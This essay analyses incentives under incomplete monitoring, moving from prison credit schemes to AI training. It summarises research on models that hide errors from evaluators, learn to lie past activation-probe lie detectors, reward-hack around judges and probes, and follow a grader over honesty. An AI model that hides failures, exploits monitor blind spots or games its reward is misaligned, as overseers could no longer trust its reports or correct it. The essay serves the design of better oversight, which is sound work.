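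Staff may see effects that these studies miss. An officer can sometimes end an argument by mentioning the days a prisoner could lose, without writing anything down. That threat works much the same whether the maximum reduction is 20 or 30 percent, so Oregon's results are weak evidence that it fails. Managers who say that credits are necessary are mostly claiming that prisons would be worse with none. The increases in Florida, Georgia and Arizona give that claim some support, but the results from Michigan and Iowa do not, and new credit rules in Indiana did not lead to the feared increase in assaults.

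Credits could also help keep a unit orderly without getting prisoners to follow the rules, because guards who can take away days of credit have more to bargain with when they trade leniency for cooperation.

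## What value to give conduct nobody observed

A supervisor still has to score a period of conduct they did not see. Default credit gives the full amount, C, as if the period had been compliant. Oregon does this for the months a prisoner spent in a county jail that sent no disciplinary documents. Verified credit gives nothing. The supervisor could also give an estimate, such as 0.8C if four in five unseen periods are probably compliant. Let u be the amount given for an unseen period.

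### When the agent cannot influence coverage

Suppose coverage is c and the supervisor recognises every violation in the conduct observed. A compliant person gets C if observed and u if not. A violator gains g from the violation and gets C − L if observed and u if not. The averages are

Compliance: cC + (1 − c)u

Violation: g + c(C − L) + (1 − c)u

Both expressions contain (1 − c)u, so the value of unseen conduct cancels when they are compared. Compliance is at least as good as violation when cL ≥ g, the same condition given earlier for default credit. Under verified credit, an observed violation earns nothing, so L equals C. A default scheme therefore gives the same incentive if it removes the whole credit when it detects a violation. In the earlier example, with 40 days at stake and a phone worth 5 days, both schemes need coverage of at least 12.5 percent.

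If one period in eight is checked, a compliant prisoner gets 40 days per period under default credit and an average of 5 under verified credit, which counts only checked periods. To give the same average, verified credit would have to award 320 days for each period checked, which would also make the incentive to comply eight times as strong.

### When the agent can choose whether to be seen

Prisoners learn which corners the cameras miss, and an AI agent may be able to take steps that no log records. Suppose C = 1, L = 1 and g = 0.5, and the agent can choose whether it is observed.

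| | Default credit (u = 1) | Verified credit (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies in view** | 1 | 1 |
| **Complies out of view** | 1 | 0 |
| **Violates in view** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Violates out of view** | **1.5** | 0.5 |

Under default credit, compliance earns the credit C, while an unseen violation earns C plus the gain g from violating. The violation therefore yields more, however small g is. A larger deduction doesn't change this because the violator never incurs it, and a larger credit doesn't because it raises both payoffs equally. The authority can only make violations harder to hide, until the effort of hiding one outweighs g.

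Under verified credit, an unseen violation yields g and visible compliance yields C, so compliance is the better choice whenever C > g. If the violation were worth 1.5 instead of 0.5, raising the credit to 2 would restore the incentive to comply. Verified credit also gives people who comply a reason to seek out checks.

If unseen conduct is credited with an estimate u, an unseen violation yields u + g, so compliance is the better choice only when u is below C − g, or 0.5 in this example. The more generous the estimate, the larger C must be relative to the gain g. If an authority gives unseen conduct 90 percent of the full credit C, then C must be more than ten times g.

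Verified credit has this advantage only if it is limited to conduct that someone checked. Suppose an agent does ten tasks worth 0.1 each, nine of them in view, and gains 0.05 from a violation in the tenth. If the checker credits only the nine, the agent gets 0.95, less than the 1.0 it would have earned by doing all ten honestly in view. If the checker sees nine good tasks and credits all ten, it gives default credit for the tenth, and the agent gets 1.05.

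### Evaluators who guess at what they did not see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of results and training favours whatever they tend to prefer. These people often see only part of what the system did. For example, someone who rates a chatbot's answer may not see the web pages the chatbot read.

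In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events s that might lie behind it. Let G(s) be the true value of s, called its return. The evaluator rates the observation at the average return under that belief. If a given course of events always produces the same observation O(s), training infers the function

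G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the evaluator considers possible. Lang and colleagues call this the observation return function. It measures how good s looks to someone who saw only O(s), and for conduct that leaves no trace it plays the role of u. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs, which they write as J_obs, when the developer wants the highest average G, written J. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that ordinary training from human feedback, without safeguards, infers G_obs.

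In their first example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with error messages discarded. The evaluator sees only the log. If the agent discards the errors and the installation fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure.

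Suppose that skipping CUDA is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If p is 0.5, the evaluator rates the silent log at −3. It then rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although the hidden failure is worse, so training favours discarding the errors. If half of all installations fail, the evaluator overrates this policy by 1.5 on average, which matches the figure Lang and colleagues report for their simulation with these probabilities. Training stops favouring hidden failures when p exceeds 5/6. In their simulations of this example, the learned policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

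### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues separate the evaluator's mistakes into two averages. E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates what a policy does, counting cases without overrating as zero, and E⁻ is the same for underrating. They also define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, which here is the truly best policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and looks better to the evaluator (higher J_obs). Discarding error messages is an example. The definition concerns only the effect on the evaluator's ratings, so it doesn't require intent to deceive.

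A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ but is truly worse, with a lower J. Lang and colleagues give the analogy of a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Spending the whole hour on the details of past work would give the adviser a more accurate picture of it but leave no time for planning.

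Their Theorem 4.5 concerns cases where training with partial observations picks a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the top rating. The chosen policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The chosen policy looks better than the best policy (its J_obs is higher) but is truly worse (its J is lower). The difference between overestimation and underestimation, E⁺ − E⁻, must therefore be larger for the chosen policy, so either its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower. A policy that has a higher E⁺ and looks better shows deceptive inflation, while one that has a lower E⁻ and is truly worse shows overjustification.

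The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. To connect it to training, Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who chooses the better-looking result more often as the gap in expected returns grows. They consider this model of the evaluator optimistic. The theorem doesn't establish how often training will choose the wrong policy or how much worse that policy will be. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, because J_obs would then equal J even if the evaluator observed nothing. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

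### Optimistic and sceptical evaluators

The second example is closer to the choice between default and verified credit. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so the log looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or skips it. Detailed logging would prove that the installation worked, but it fills the log with text the evaluator would rather not read. The best policy is to install NumPy with normal logging.

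In the simulations, half the installations succeeded. The reported errors imply that a successful installation with normal logging was worth 5 and skipping the installation was worth 0. When the evaluator was 90 percent confident that a silent log meant success, it rated the log 4.5 out of 5, and the learned policy skipped NumPy. When the evaluator was only 10 percent confident, it rated the log 0.5, and the policy installed NumPy with detailed logging.

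The optimistic evaluator resembles default credit, because an agent that stays silent still gets nearly full marks and so has little reason to do the work. Under the sceptical evaluator, which resembles verified credit, the agent does the work but also spends effort proving that it did, and here the proof made the result worse.

The likeness is inexact. Default credit follows a rule, so a prisoner gets it even if every officer suspects a hidden phone, whereas an evaluator's belief can take any value and depends on what the log shows. A sceptical evaluator can also be harsher than a verified-credit scheme, which only withholds a reward. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure rates the log at −5.4, lower than a visible failure. When only one installation in ten would succeed, the best policy was to skip CUDA, but the learned policy tried to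 install it because the evaluator rated a visible failure above a silent log.

An evaluator can also be optimistic without presuming compliance. The one who rated a silent log at −3 thought it a bad sign but still preferred it to a visible failure at −5. In terms of credit, someone who has already committed a violation gains by hiding it whenever u is above C − L, while planning an unseen violation is worthwhile only when u is above C − g. With C = L = 1 and g = 0.5, these thresholds are 0 and 0.5, so an estimate of 0.3 would deter planned violations but still encourage people to conceal those they had committed.

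The two failures can also overlap. The policy that skipped NumPy meets the formal definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though it did not justify anything. It never installs NumPy, so it has no successful installations to be underrated. Its E⁻ is therefore zero, and its true return is lower than that of the best policy.

### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

A developer who knew the evaluator's belief could infer the true returns from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had chosen a wrong policy, and found the best policy in three. Their theory did not guarantee success in one of those three, and they attributed that result to luck.

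The method failed in a CUDA case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded the error messages. The ratings therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A return function that assigns an absurdly high value to success with errors discarded, and a correspondingly low value to normal success, fits the ratings as well as the true function. More feedback of the same kind cannot distinguish the two functions. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, so the feedback determines the returns up to a constant.

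Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that developers have to specify these beliefs by hand, which does not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and report deception. A separate verifier checks the reports and penalises the agent for those it confirms. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, honesty is the agent's best choice if the expected penalty exceeds the extra overrating that deception brings. This condition has the same form as qL ≥ g, with the extra overrating as the gain. But the guarantee depends on complete coverage, because the monitor sees everything the agent does.

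### Treating the reward as missing

Another approach is to leave the score blank and record that nobody judged the conduct. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) build a theory of reinforcement learning on this idea in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. In their framework, every action has a reward, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent receives it. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is still bad, and the robot should not take the lack of a reprimand as indifference.

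One study tested several ways of handling a missing reward on a grid of nine squares. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 10 for entering certain penalty squares. It saw these rewards only if it asked for monitoring, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) later repeated the comparison with neural networks and a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

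| Treatment of a missing reward | Grid with penalty squares | Plant-watering robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as 0** | Crosses penalty squares unmonitored, then asks for monitoring at the goal | Keeps asking for monitoring |
| **Learn nothing from that step** | Asks for monitoring at every step | Asks for monitoring when watering |
| **Predict it from rewards seen elsewhere** | Avoids the penalties and never asks for monitoring | Soon stops asking and performs almost as well as possible |

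Counting a missing reward as 0 has two effects that the agent learned to exploit, even though 0 looks like a neutral score. It acts as default credit for the penalty squares, because an unseen violation then scores the same as an ordinary move on the grid, which is also worth 0. For the goal, it acts as verified credit, because success earns nothing unless the monitor is on.

Skipping the update avoids inventing a score, but it leaves the agent untrained for when it isn't monitored. In a version of the grid where pressing a button switched the monitor on and off, the agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

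The third treatment worked because it based the reward on the action, whether or not the monitor was on. The agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each square and used that average whenever the monitor was off. It had learned under monitoring that a penalty square reduces its reward by 10, so it counted the same loss when unmonitored.

A prison could not copy this method directly. In the grid, the agent's action is available and only the score is missing, but an officer who never saw a prisoner's conduct has no action to look up. AI training is often closer to the grid, because the developer usually has the full text of answers that no monitor has read.

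### When some rewards are never visible

The running average needs at least one observed reward for every action. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can never see some of the rewards. Its algorithm assumes the worst possible value for any reward it has not observed after enough attempts. In one example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never find out what is on the left, so the cautious choice is the gold, even if the treasure is there.

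Assuming the worst from the start would discourage the agent from finding out which rewards it can observe. The algorithm therefore spends some episodes looking for unseen rewards and the others acting on its pessimistic estimates. Assuming the best, a common way to encourage exploration, also fails. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that must press a button to see what two coins are worth. An optimistic agent values them equally and takes the nearer, smaller coin without pressing the button.

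Kazemipour and colleagues tested their algorithm on a larger grid where some squares carried a penalty of 10 that the agent never saw. The algorithm learned to avoid those squares, even when the monitor was on but showed the other rewards only 5 percent of the time, whereas the best earlier method kept entering them.

Pessimism removes the advantage of unseen violations, but it also rules out good conduct where nobody can observe it. Neural networks offer a less drastic option because they can apply what they learned from monitored conduct to similar unmonitored conduct. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put the watering robot in a room with only the left half monitored. It watered plants properly on both sides and predicted rewards about as accurately on the right as on the left.

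The researchers then placed cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a 1-point penalty. The robot had never seen a cactus under monitoring, and it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. Its predictions were almost perfect for conduct it had seen rewarded but badly wrong for the cacti.

A more cautious version of the robot trained 500 prediction models and chose actions based on the lower of their predicted scores. It watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the original robot, and watered familiar plants slightly more. Caution helped because the models' predictions differed for unfamiliar plants. If all the models had made the same mistake, even the lower scores would have favored watering.

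The researchers put the cacti in the unmonitored half, but an agent that can choose where to act may keep its violations for unmonitored places. Its conduct under monitoring could then be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

### What these methods need to know about the monitor

Parisi and colleagues prove that the running average leads to the best policy, assuming that there are a finite number of situations and that the agent can reach each one again and again. Every action's reward must also be visible at least some of the time, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning that it reports either the true reward or nothing.

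The agent must be able to tell a missing reward from a reward of zero, and to see the monitor's current state, such as whether it is on. It doesn't need to know in advance how the monitor works, but when Kazemipour and colleagues gave their algorithm that knowledge in the test with 5 percent visibility, it needed about 30 percent fewer steps. Their bound on learning time grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Reducing that chance from 100 to 5 percent makes the bound 20 times as large.

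Under many default credit schemes, a clean record looks the same whether or not anyone checked the conduct. Recording the difference would be easy in AI training, where a program can log which answers the monitor checked.

Ensuring that rewards are truthful is harder. If a monitor reads a hack and fails to recognise it, it reports a false reward, which the learning algorithm treats as real. Marking unread answers as missing therefore deals with incomplete coverage but does not improve the monitor's recall.

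The earlier batch of sixteen answers shows how much this could help. When the monitor read half of them, the developer needed a deduction of 9.0 to make hacking unprofitable. If the developer leaves the eight unread answers out of the update, and the remaining answers are typical, the detection probability among them is 1/2 and the false-flag rate is 1/6, so a deduction of 4.5 is enough. The deduction can be smaller because the gain from a hack is part of the reward, so leaving out an unread hack also withholds the gain. In prison, by contrast, giving no credit for an unobserved month doesn't take away what the prisoner gained from a violation, such as the use of a phone.

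## What models learn when detectors miss some violations

A prisoner who loses 40 days of credit for a smuggled phone is the same person afterwards, and can weigh the risk of losing more days when deciding whether to get another. A language model in training never receives a reward it can keep or spend. The reward only makes answers like those it has already written more or less likely, so deductions select which behaviour persists.

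A policy can learn to avoid detection without intending to. Suppose a model cheats in two ways, and its monitor always catches the first and always misses the second. Deductions make the first kind rarer, while the second keeps its full reward and becomes more common. After enough rounds of training, the model still cheats, but the monitor rarely flags it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the Price equation to track how a model's traits change during training. In this formula from evolutionary biology, a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with reproductive success. With reward in place of reproductive success, the formula closely matched how traits rose and fell in small training experiments. Among violations, escaping a flag correlates with reward, because only flagged violations lose credit.

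### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested how accurate a detector has to be to prevent this. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts those facts. In one example, the background includes a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

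The experiment simulates two kinds of human labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless someone alerts them to it, while expensive labellers recognise lies and strongly prefer the truth. A lie detector, which is a probe on the internal activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is used to choose which answers go to the expensive labellers. If it raises no flag, the cheap labeller's preference is used.

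An undetected lie is worth +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1. Because an expensive labeller reviews every flag, a false flag takes nothing from a truthful answer. If the detector misses lies at random and its recall is r, a lie earns on average

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

The expected score for lying equals the 1 point for telling the truth when r is one third. The inequality q ≥ g/L gives the same threshold, since the gain from lying is 1 and the deduction is 3. By this arithmetic, a detector that catches half of all lies should be more than good enough to make telling the truth score higher.

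Cundy and Gleave then trained models in two ways. GRPO, the algorithm used in the coding experiments, is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it writes during training. A second model, called a reward model, has learned to predict the labellers' preferences and scores those answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset instead of writing its own.

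With GRPO, the models' rate of lying jumped to more than 85 percent once the detector's recall fell below roughly 75 percent. With DPO, lying increased gradually as recall fell and stayed under 25 percent at realistic levels of recall. The table shows three of the trained models, each of which Cundy and Gleave examined on 100 questions.

| Training method | Detector's recall | Average reward for a lie if misses are random | Share of answers that were lies |
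|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In every row, a lie should have earned less than the truth on average, yet one of the models lied almost all the time.

### Chance gaps and predictable gaps

The labels do not explain that model. In the simulation, labellers choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73 percent of the time. For a detected lie, the stated rate is 5 percent, although the paper's formula gives about 12 percent. Labellers prefer the truth more often than not once the detector's recall passes 34 percent using the stated rate, or 38 percent using the formula.

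The break-even calculation goes wrong because it assumes that every lie is equally likely to go undetected. A detector has a chance gap if it is equally likely to miss any violation, and a predictable gap if it misses some kinds of violation much more often than others. Searching cells on randomly chosen days leaves a chance gap, while a corridor without a camera leaves a predictable one.

A detector with 70 percent recall might miss lies at random or consistently miss one kind. If it misses 30 percent of lies at random, every lie earns −0.1 on average, well below the 1 that the truth earns. But if it catches all lies of kind A, which make up 70 percent of the total, and none of kind B, the average lie still earns −0.1, while a lie of kind A earns −1 and one of kind B earns 2. More generally, if the detector misses a given kind of lie with probability m, that kind earns 3m − 1 on average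 and beats the truth whenever m is above two thirds, regardless of the detector's overall recall.

The next table follows the second case, starting with a model that lies half the time. In each round, a simplified training rule multiplies the weight of each kind of answer by e^(R/2), where R is the reward for that kind of answer.

| Rounds of training | Truthful answers | Lies of kind A | Lies of kind B | Recall |
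|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 70% |
| 1 | 57% | 15% | 28% | 34% |
| 2 | 52% | 5% | 43% | 10% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.4% | 69% | 0.6% |

Lying falls at first, which a developer could easily mistake for success, then rises as kind B becomes dominant. The detector's recall drops sharply even though the detector has not changed. If the misses had been random, the same rule would have made about 90 percent of answers truthful by the fourth round.

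Several results suggest that Cundy and Gleave's detector had predictable gaps. Nearly all the lies told by the model in the first row scored below the detector's threshold. If it had missed lies at random, it would have gone on flagging 57 percent of them. The detector used the original Llama model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could lower its scores only by changing what it wrote.

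The GRPO models also learned from a reward model rather than directly from the detector, and the reward model had to learn from examples which lies the detector missed. At high recall the dataset contains few undetected lies, so the reward model mostly scores all lies as bad. If this explains why a good detector produced honest models, honesty should be harder to achieve when the reward model has more information about the detector. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a reward model trained on the true reward of every answer. The policy then became honest only when the detector's recall reached about 75 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the standard reward model. The paper's main text puts the standard figure nearer 70 to 75 percent, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it goes in the expected direction.

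As recall fell from 88 to 70 percent, the share of undetected lies that the better-informed reward model recognised rose from 35 to 55 percent, while the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25 to about 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in recognition could cause so large a change by itself. But selection can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, because a kind of lie tends to disappear if it scores slightly below the truth and to become dominant if it scores slightly above.

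A recall of 75 percent was enough in this experiment because training's search was imperfect, so it is not a general safety standard. If the reward model reproduced the detector exactly and training searched for long enough, any predictable gap in detection would let some kind of lie earn more reward than the truth.

### What limits the search

Regularisation limited it in the GRPO runs. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which rarely lied in this case. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. In theory, the optimal policy's odds of one answer against another are the reference model's odds times e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two answers' rewards.

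When an undetected lie is compared with the truth, d is 1. Suppose a certain undetectable lie appears in one of every 100,000 answers from the reference model. With β at 0.2, it appears in about 0.15 percent of the best policy's answers. It appears in 18 percent with β at 0.1, the default in the experiment, and in nearly 100 percent with β at 0.05. Real training stops before it reaches these rates, but they show that a modest change in β can make a rare lie common.

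Cundy and Gleave's results fit this pattern. With recall around 70 percent, the rate of lying fell towards zero as they raised β, but when β was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. With recall around 90 percent, β mattered much less. They question whether developers of the largest models could use a high β, since modern training uses ever lower values. Wong and colleagues set β at 0.001 in their coding runs.

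DPO limits the search in a different way. A GRPO model writes eight answers to the same question and gets a score for each, so training can pick out small differences between lies that score well and lies that do not. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to separate what helped a lie escape detection from everything else in the answer. The DPO models seem to have learned roughly how often labellers preferred lies, but not which lies the detector missed. Given the stated preference rates, lies would win about 17 percent of comparisons at 82 percent recall, and the model lied in 15 percent of its answers. However, developers usually get better results from on-policy training, so choosing DPO for safety can reduce performance.

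False flags mattered in a version of the scheme that gave every flagged answer a reward of −1 without review by an expensive labeller. At 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false-flag rate, this saved 48,600 expensive reviews. In preliminary results, most models were honest when recall was between 80 and 90 percent, but lying increased again above 90 percent, where false flags became common. Catching nearly every lie with this detector meant flagging more than 10 percent of truthful answers, so models could gain reward by avoiding flags even when they answered truthfully.

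These results come from one dataset and from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and tests of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Detectors could work better with larger models, since their ability to separate lies from truth improved steadily up to 70 billion parameters. But larger models could also learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples.

### Monitors that make random errors

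Wong and colleagues came closer to testing chance gaps directly. They knew which answers in the coding environment were hacks, so they could build artificial monitors that were correct except for a fixed share of random errors. A model can't learn to exploit such errors because they follow no pattern. The researchers compared these monitors with a real probe and a real judge, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the problems.

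Before training, the judge correctly classified about 86 percent of the answers in a test set, and the probe about 76 percent. During training, artificial monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Most runs with the real monitors ended in hacking. A run counted as hacking if more answers exploited the loophole than solved the problem, or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

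For the 90 percent monitor, Wong and colleagues give an expected reward of 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A successful hack earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 if the monitor catches it, so it averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. When hacking began to spread, honest attempts solved about 35 percent of problems, so an honest attempt averaged 0.5 for code that compiled plus 0.35 × 3.0 for correctness, minus 0.1 × 3.0 for false flags, or 1.25. Wong and colleagues describe the false flags as falling on correct attempts, but the 1.25 figure is right only if they fall on a tenth of all honest attempts.

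The same calculation for the other monitors, using their error rates before training, gives the following.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
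| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The real monitors' initial accuracy explains part of their failure, even without evasion. The probe caught so few hacks that hacking earned more reward on average than not hacking from the start, and the judge only just made the two averages equal. But based on the table, the 70 percent monitor should have done much worse than the judge, and it did not. Something must have made the judge less effective during training than its initial accuracy suggested.

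In the three runs in which Wong and colleagues analysed the judge's accuracy, it was 43 percent lower by the end, because the hacks had changed in ways that the judge tended to miss. In runs with a probe, the model at first exploited a predictable gap by producing hacks that the probe had always been bad at recognising. Later, the model's internal activations changed too, which created a new gap because the probe gave lower scores to hacks that it would previously have caught.

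Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in training. Four language models performed similarly as judges on the test set, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once training began. Models trained with GLM 5.1, the most successful judge, solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with the original judge. Letting judges reason before scoring helped one and made another worse.

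### Larger penalties and dropped answers

If the monitor misses violations at random, a larger deduction lowers the average reward for every violation. If its misses are predictable, a violation it misses earns more than one it catches by the amount of the deduction, so a larger deduction also strengthens the selection for violations that escape detection.

Wong and colleagues set the penalty at half, one and two times the correctness reward and varied how readily the monitor raised flags. Early in training, they measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward. Runs with a higher ratio had less hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but they also tended, more weakly, to have larger shifts in the activations that the probes relied on. The lightest and rarest penalties did nothing to stop hacking. In those runs, hacking increased the model's reward despite the occasional deduction,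 so the model did not need to evade the monitor. When the penalty was scaled by the monitor's score and set at twice the correctness reward, the model ended up returning only incorrect answers in 40 percent of runs.

Dropping flagged answers from the update avoids some of this pressure. When the monitor was a probe, this prevented any measurable shift in activations, but hacking still occurred in some runs through the probe's existing errors. Dropping answers did not help when the monitor was a judge.

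Dropping detected hacks from the batch is a weaker deterrent than penalizing them. A penalty lowers the average reward for hacking. If the algorithm drops detected hacks instead, the only hacks left are undetected ones with their full reward of 3.5, so hacking earns more than honest attempts at any recall below 100 percent. Higher recall leaves fewer hacks to learn from and slows their spread, which may be enough in a run of 400 steps, but training still favors hacking. Leaving out answers that no monitor has read, however, takes credit away from undetected hacks.

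*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing bad examples also often works surprisingly poorly in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating sample answers. For two of the behaviours Engels and Nanda studied, having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. This suggests that unflagged examples can carry a trait that filtering was meant to remove, although reinforcement learning may differ.

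Making the task easier proved more helpful. If s is the share of problems that honest attempts solve, and the penalty equals the correctness reward, then an honest attempt earns at least as much as a hack when

q − f ≥ 1 − s

At a 35 percent solve rate, recall has to exceed the false-flag rate by 65 percentage points, and the judge fell just short. At 49 percent, the required gap is only 51 points. Wong and colleagues compared the standard problems, where the untrained model solved 20 percent, with an easier set, where it solved 49 percent. Without a monitor, every run on the standard set ended in hacking, but only 60 percent of runs on the easier set did. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made only a minor difference, so the easier problems did more than briefly delay hacking.

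### Better designs in two other environments

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two more environments. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions. It earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested, which counted as hacking. In the other, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of factual claims. The model could hack this reward by filling the biography with false claims.

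The improved designs lowered the threshold for flagging an answer and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, with probes, dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. The table shows the change relative to training with no monitor.

| Environment and monitor | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical, probe** | No reduction in hacking | Hacking down 22.4 points, performance down 1.2 |
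| **Medical, judge** | Some reduction | Hacking down 23.2 points, no loss of performance |
| **Biography, probe** | No reduction | Hacking down about 9 points |
| **Biography, judge** | No reduction | Hacking down 86.2 points, to none |

In the medical environment, both improved versions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this with a threshold that caught 75 percent of hacks in a test set but also flagged 48 percent of honest answers. Penalising that many honest answers would have overwhelmed the reward, but dropping them only reduced the amount of data.

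A monitor's recall can depend heavily on the behavior it is applied to. The biography probe caught 68 percent of hacks in the test set but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the model learned to hack during training. The improved judge eliminated biographies that counted as hacks, which were those that were very detailed and had fewer than a fifth of their claims supported by the reference text. But the reference text still supported only 32 percent of the claims in the average biography. That was better than the 11 percent without a monitor and the 23 percent before training, but well short of the 49 percent that the model reached when training had no loophole.

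No method Wong and colleagues tried removed all hacking without some effect on performance across the environments. They tested only one small model, which answered without writing out any reasoning first.

### Models that side with their grader

In these experiments, selection favoured whatever the monitor missed, and the model did not need to represent the monitor. But training could also favour a more general policy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. A model with this policy would behave more like a prisoner who knows which cells officers search.

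Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe in ordinary use, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader acts like one that follows the developer. They therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them further on made-up documents. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's indicated the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

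In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise at two points in a version of o3's reinforcement learning that had no safety training.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

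The late model was more honest than the early one when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, so a developer who tested only that condition would have seen honesty improve. Across 14 coding tests, models from later in training also followed the grader's supposed preferences on programming style more often. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference between them changed little over training.

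Rewarding hacks appears to make a model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. A monitor that misses hacks might therefore have this effect, as well as teaching the model a particular hack. The effect of occasional misses could be far smaller, though, because the cheating version had much more direct training in hacking than an imperfect monitor would normally allow.

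The o3 results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Some models also recognised that they were being tested on whether they would side with the grader, which can distort the measurement. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in an AI safety course, tried to replicate the effect by comparing Olmo 3, an openly documented model, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One attempt on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

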